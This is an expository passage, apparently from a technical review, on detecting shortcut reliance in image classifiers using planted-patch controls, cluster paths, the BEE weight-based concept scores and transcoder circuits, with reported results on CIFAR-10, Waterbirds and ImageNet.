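When an intervention finds no reliance, the researcher needs to know whether it would have detected reliance if there had been any. Planting a shortcut in the training data as a positive control tests this. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), Kroeger and Bindschaedler added a coloured patch to each CIFAR-10 picture of a cat or dog. The patch was red for cats and blue for dogs with 90% probability.

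A small network trained on these images was right 96.5% of the time on test images with the same correlation. Randomising the patch colours reduced its accuracy to 54%. A network that used only the patch, and guessed when the colour was unhelpful, would score about 95% and 50% on the two tests, so this one had learned very little about the animals.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler then ran k-means on the activations at each of four layers. An image's path is the sequence of clusters it falls into across these layers. Almost all of the 10,000 images followed one of three paths.

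| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | many other colours |

The first two paths match the animals almost as well as they match the colours, so comparing them only with the class labels would hide the network's reliance on colour. The exceptions show this reliance, since at least 50 of the 52 cats on the dog path had a blue patch. The third path contains images with neither of the usual colours, split almost evenly between the classes. Average purity over the paths was 0.96 on normal test images and 0.54 on those with random colours.

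The paths recovered the planted shortcut, but they do not prove that the model relies on it, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe them as correlational. A bright patch might well dominate a network's clusters even if its predictions did not depend on the patch. The evidence of reliance is that accuracy fell after the colours changed.

One negative control is to train a second network on pictures whose patches had random colours from the start. If its representations of the images also clustered by colour, the clusters would show only that the patch is easy to encode. *Representation Is Not Reliance* made a similar comparison and found that the patterns remained separable in the model trained without the bias.

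A planted patch is also easier to find than most real shortcuts because it has a fixed shape and a strong colour. Passing this control shows that a method can detect a conspicuous cue. A researcher looking for subtle textures should plant a subtle texture.

### Reading reliance from the weights

To swap a background or remove a concept, the researcher must know which feature to change. Masking patches or removing tokens one at a time doesn't require this knowledge, but it only shows which part of an image mattered, not which feature of that part. Clusters can suggest a feature to test, but a shortcut present in every image of a class may not split that class into separate clusters. If the data also contain no counterexamples, the model's errors won't expose the shortcut either. The classifier's weights may still reveal the dependence, because training adjusted them to use the feature.

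*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method, BEE, which trains a linear layer on the image vectors of a fixed model such as CLIP. The weights for each class start as the text vector of the class name. Training then moves them towards whatever else helps predict the class, including shortcuts.

To identify these, BEE needs a list of candidates. A captioning model describes the training images, and a program extracts the most important phrases. A language model and WordNet then remove phrases that refer to a class, which leaves concepts such as "forest" and "lake". With $w_k$ for the trained weights of class $k$ and $t_i$ for the text vector of concept $i$, the score is

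$$s_{k,i}=w_k^\top t_i-\min_{k'}w_{k'}^\top t_i.$$

If "lake" has a similarity of 0.30 with the weights for "waterbird" and 0.12 with those for "landbird", its score for "waterbird" is the difference, 0.18. BEE sorts the concepts by score and keeps those before the point where the curve of sorted scores flattens. For waterbirds on the usual dataset, the concepts it kept included "water", "lake", "pond" and "boat".

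The formula works less well with many classes, because it compares each class with the one least similar to the concept. In ImageNet, "grass" could score highly for a hundred animals at once if its similarity with "teapot" is low, and it would then be little help in telling those animals apart. A high score is a reason to test whether the model relies on a concept, but the score alone isn't evidence that it does.

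Păduraru and colleagues tested some of their ImageNet findings with generated images. BEE had linked firemen to the class "fire truck", so they generated 1,000 images of a peafowl and 1,000 of firemen with a peafowl, and checked by hand that the images matched the prompts. The classifier labelled every image without firemen correctly. With firemen present, it labelled 5.3% of the images "peafowl" and 93.4% "fire truck", although none showed a fire truck.

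The pictures without firemen control for the effect of using generated images, and the classifier had no trouble with the peafowl in them. They do not control for clutter, since adding people may make the bird smaller or hide part of it. A prompt with gardeners instead of firemen would control for that, but clutter cannot easily explain why nearly all the errors were "fire truck". In a second test, with shrimp and pasta next to a Bernese mountain dog, correct answers fell from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% of the answers were the expected "American lobster", so much of the fall may have other causes.

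The same pictures also caused errors in networks that other people had trained on ImageNet. When firemen were in the picture, a ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl and a Swin transformer 81.5%. This suggests that the association comes largely from ImageNet, but that how much a network relies on it depends on the network.

To test BEE on training data without counterexamples, Păduraru and colleagues removed all the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the Waterbirds training set. An ordinary linear classifier then reached 43.2% accuracy in the worst group. When they penalised the classifier for treating BEE's concepts as evidence for one class over the other, accuracy rose to 57.9%. Using random class-neutral concepts instead gave 46.6%, so most of the gain came from BEE's choice of concepts. On CelebA, accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

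BEE can find only concepts that appear in the captions. A captioning model may well include a fireman but omit a faint watermark or a grey border. BEE also requires a model that represents text and images in the same space.

### Concepts with high weight that rarely appear

Concept circuits can be built without a list of words. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) builds them with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles an SAE, but it uses the concepts in one layer and all earlier ones to reproduce what one part of that layer computes, rather than to rebuild an activation. Its weights therefore show how strongly a concept in one layer can influence a concept in a later one.

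Let $d_{s,l}$ be the direction that concept $s$ adds to layer $l$, and let $e_t$ be the direction to which a later concept $t$ responds. The weight of the link is

$$w_{s\to t}=\Big(\sum_l d_{s,l}\Big)\cdot e_t,$$

where the sum covers the layers between the two concepts. A large weight has no effect in practice if the concepts never occur together, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by the share of cases in which both are active.

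To test these adjusted weights, they took 50 ImageNet classes, replaced the ten most heavily weighted concepts with their average values, and measured the accuracy on each class. In CLIP, mean accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts gave 66%. Choosing the concepts to replace by their unadjusted weights gave 48%, and choosing them by how often they occur together gave 50%. The effect was smaller in DINO, where accuracy fell from 76% to 62%, compared with 73% for random concepts. On average, the adjusted weights identify concepts that matter to the predictions.

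To find shortcuts, Chen and colleagues compare a concept's weight with how often the concept appears in pictures of the class. They combine pictures from ImageNet and two other collections to reduce the influence of any one dataset. They flag a concept as spurious if it has a high weight but rarely appears with the class. In an ImageNet transformer, this method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Earlier research had also identified both. No one had to suggest the features in advance, but a person still had to look at the images to name them.

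These examples come from only two classes, so they do not show how many harmless concepts the method would flag. It is also unclear which weight the search uses. The adjusted weight already includes how often two concepts occur together, so using it would push down the concepts the method is meant to find.

More seriously, the rule works only for shortcut features that are uncommon in the comparison pictures. Chen and colleagues call a concept causal if it has a high weight and often appears with the class. Most photographs of ducks and gulls probably show water, so the rule could label water causal when a classifier relies on it as a shortcut.

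Their test on Waterbirds avoids this problem by using the background labels. They extracted one circuit from images with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds, then replaced the concepts that appeared in only one circuit with their average values. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP rose from 48% to 71% on waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% on landbirds on land. When they replaced random active concepts instead, the accuracies were 22% and 100%.

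The random edit made the classifier favour landbirds, which shows that an edit can bias it towards one class in general. The chosen edit might have a milder bias towards waterbirds, which would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land without reducing reliance on the background. Accuracy on landbirds on water would reveal such a bias, because the classifier is most likely to mistake these birds for waterbirds, but Chen and colleagues report results only for the two groups on land.
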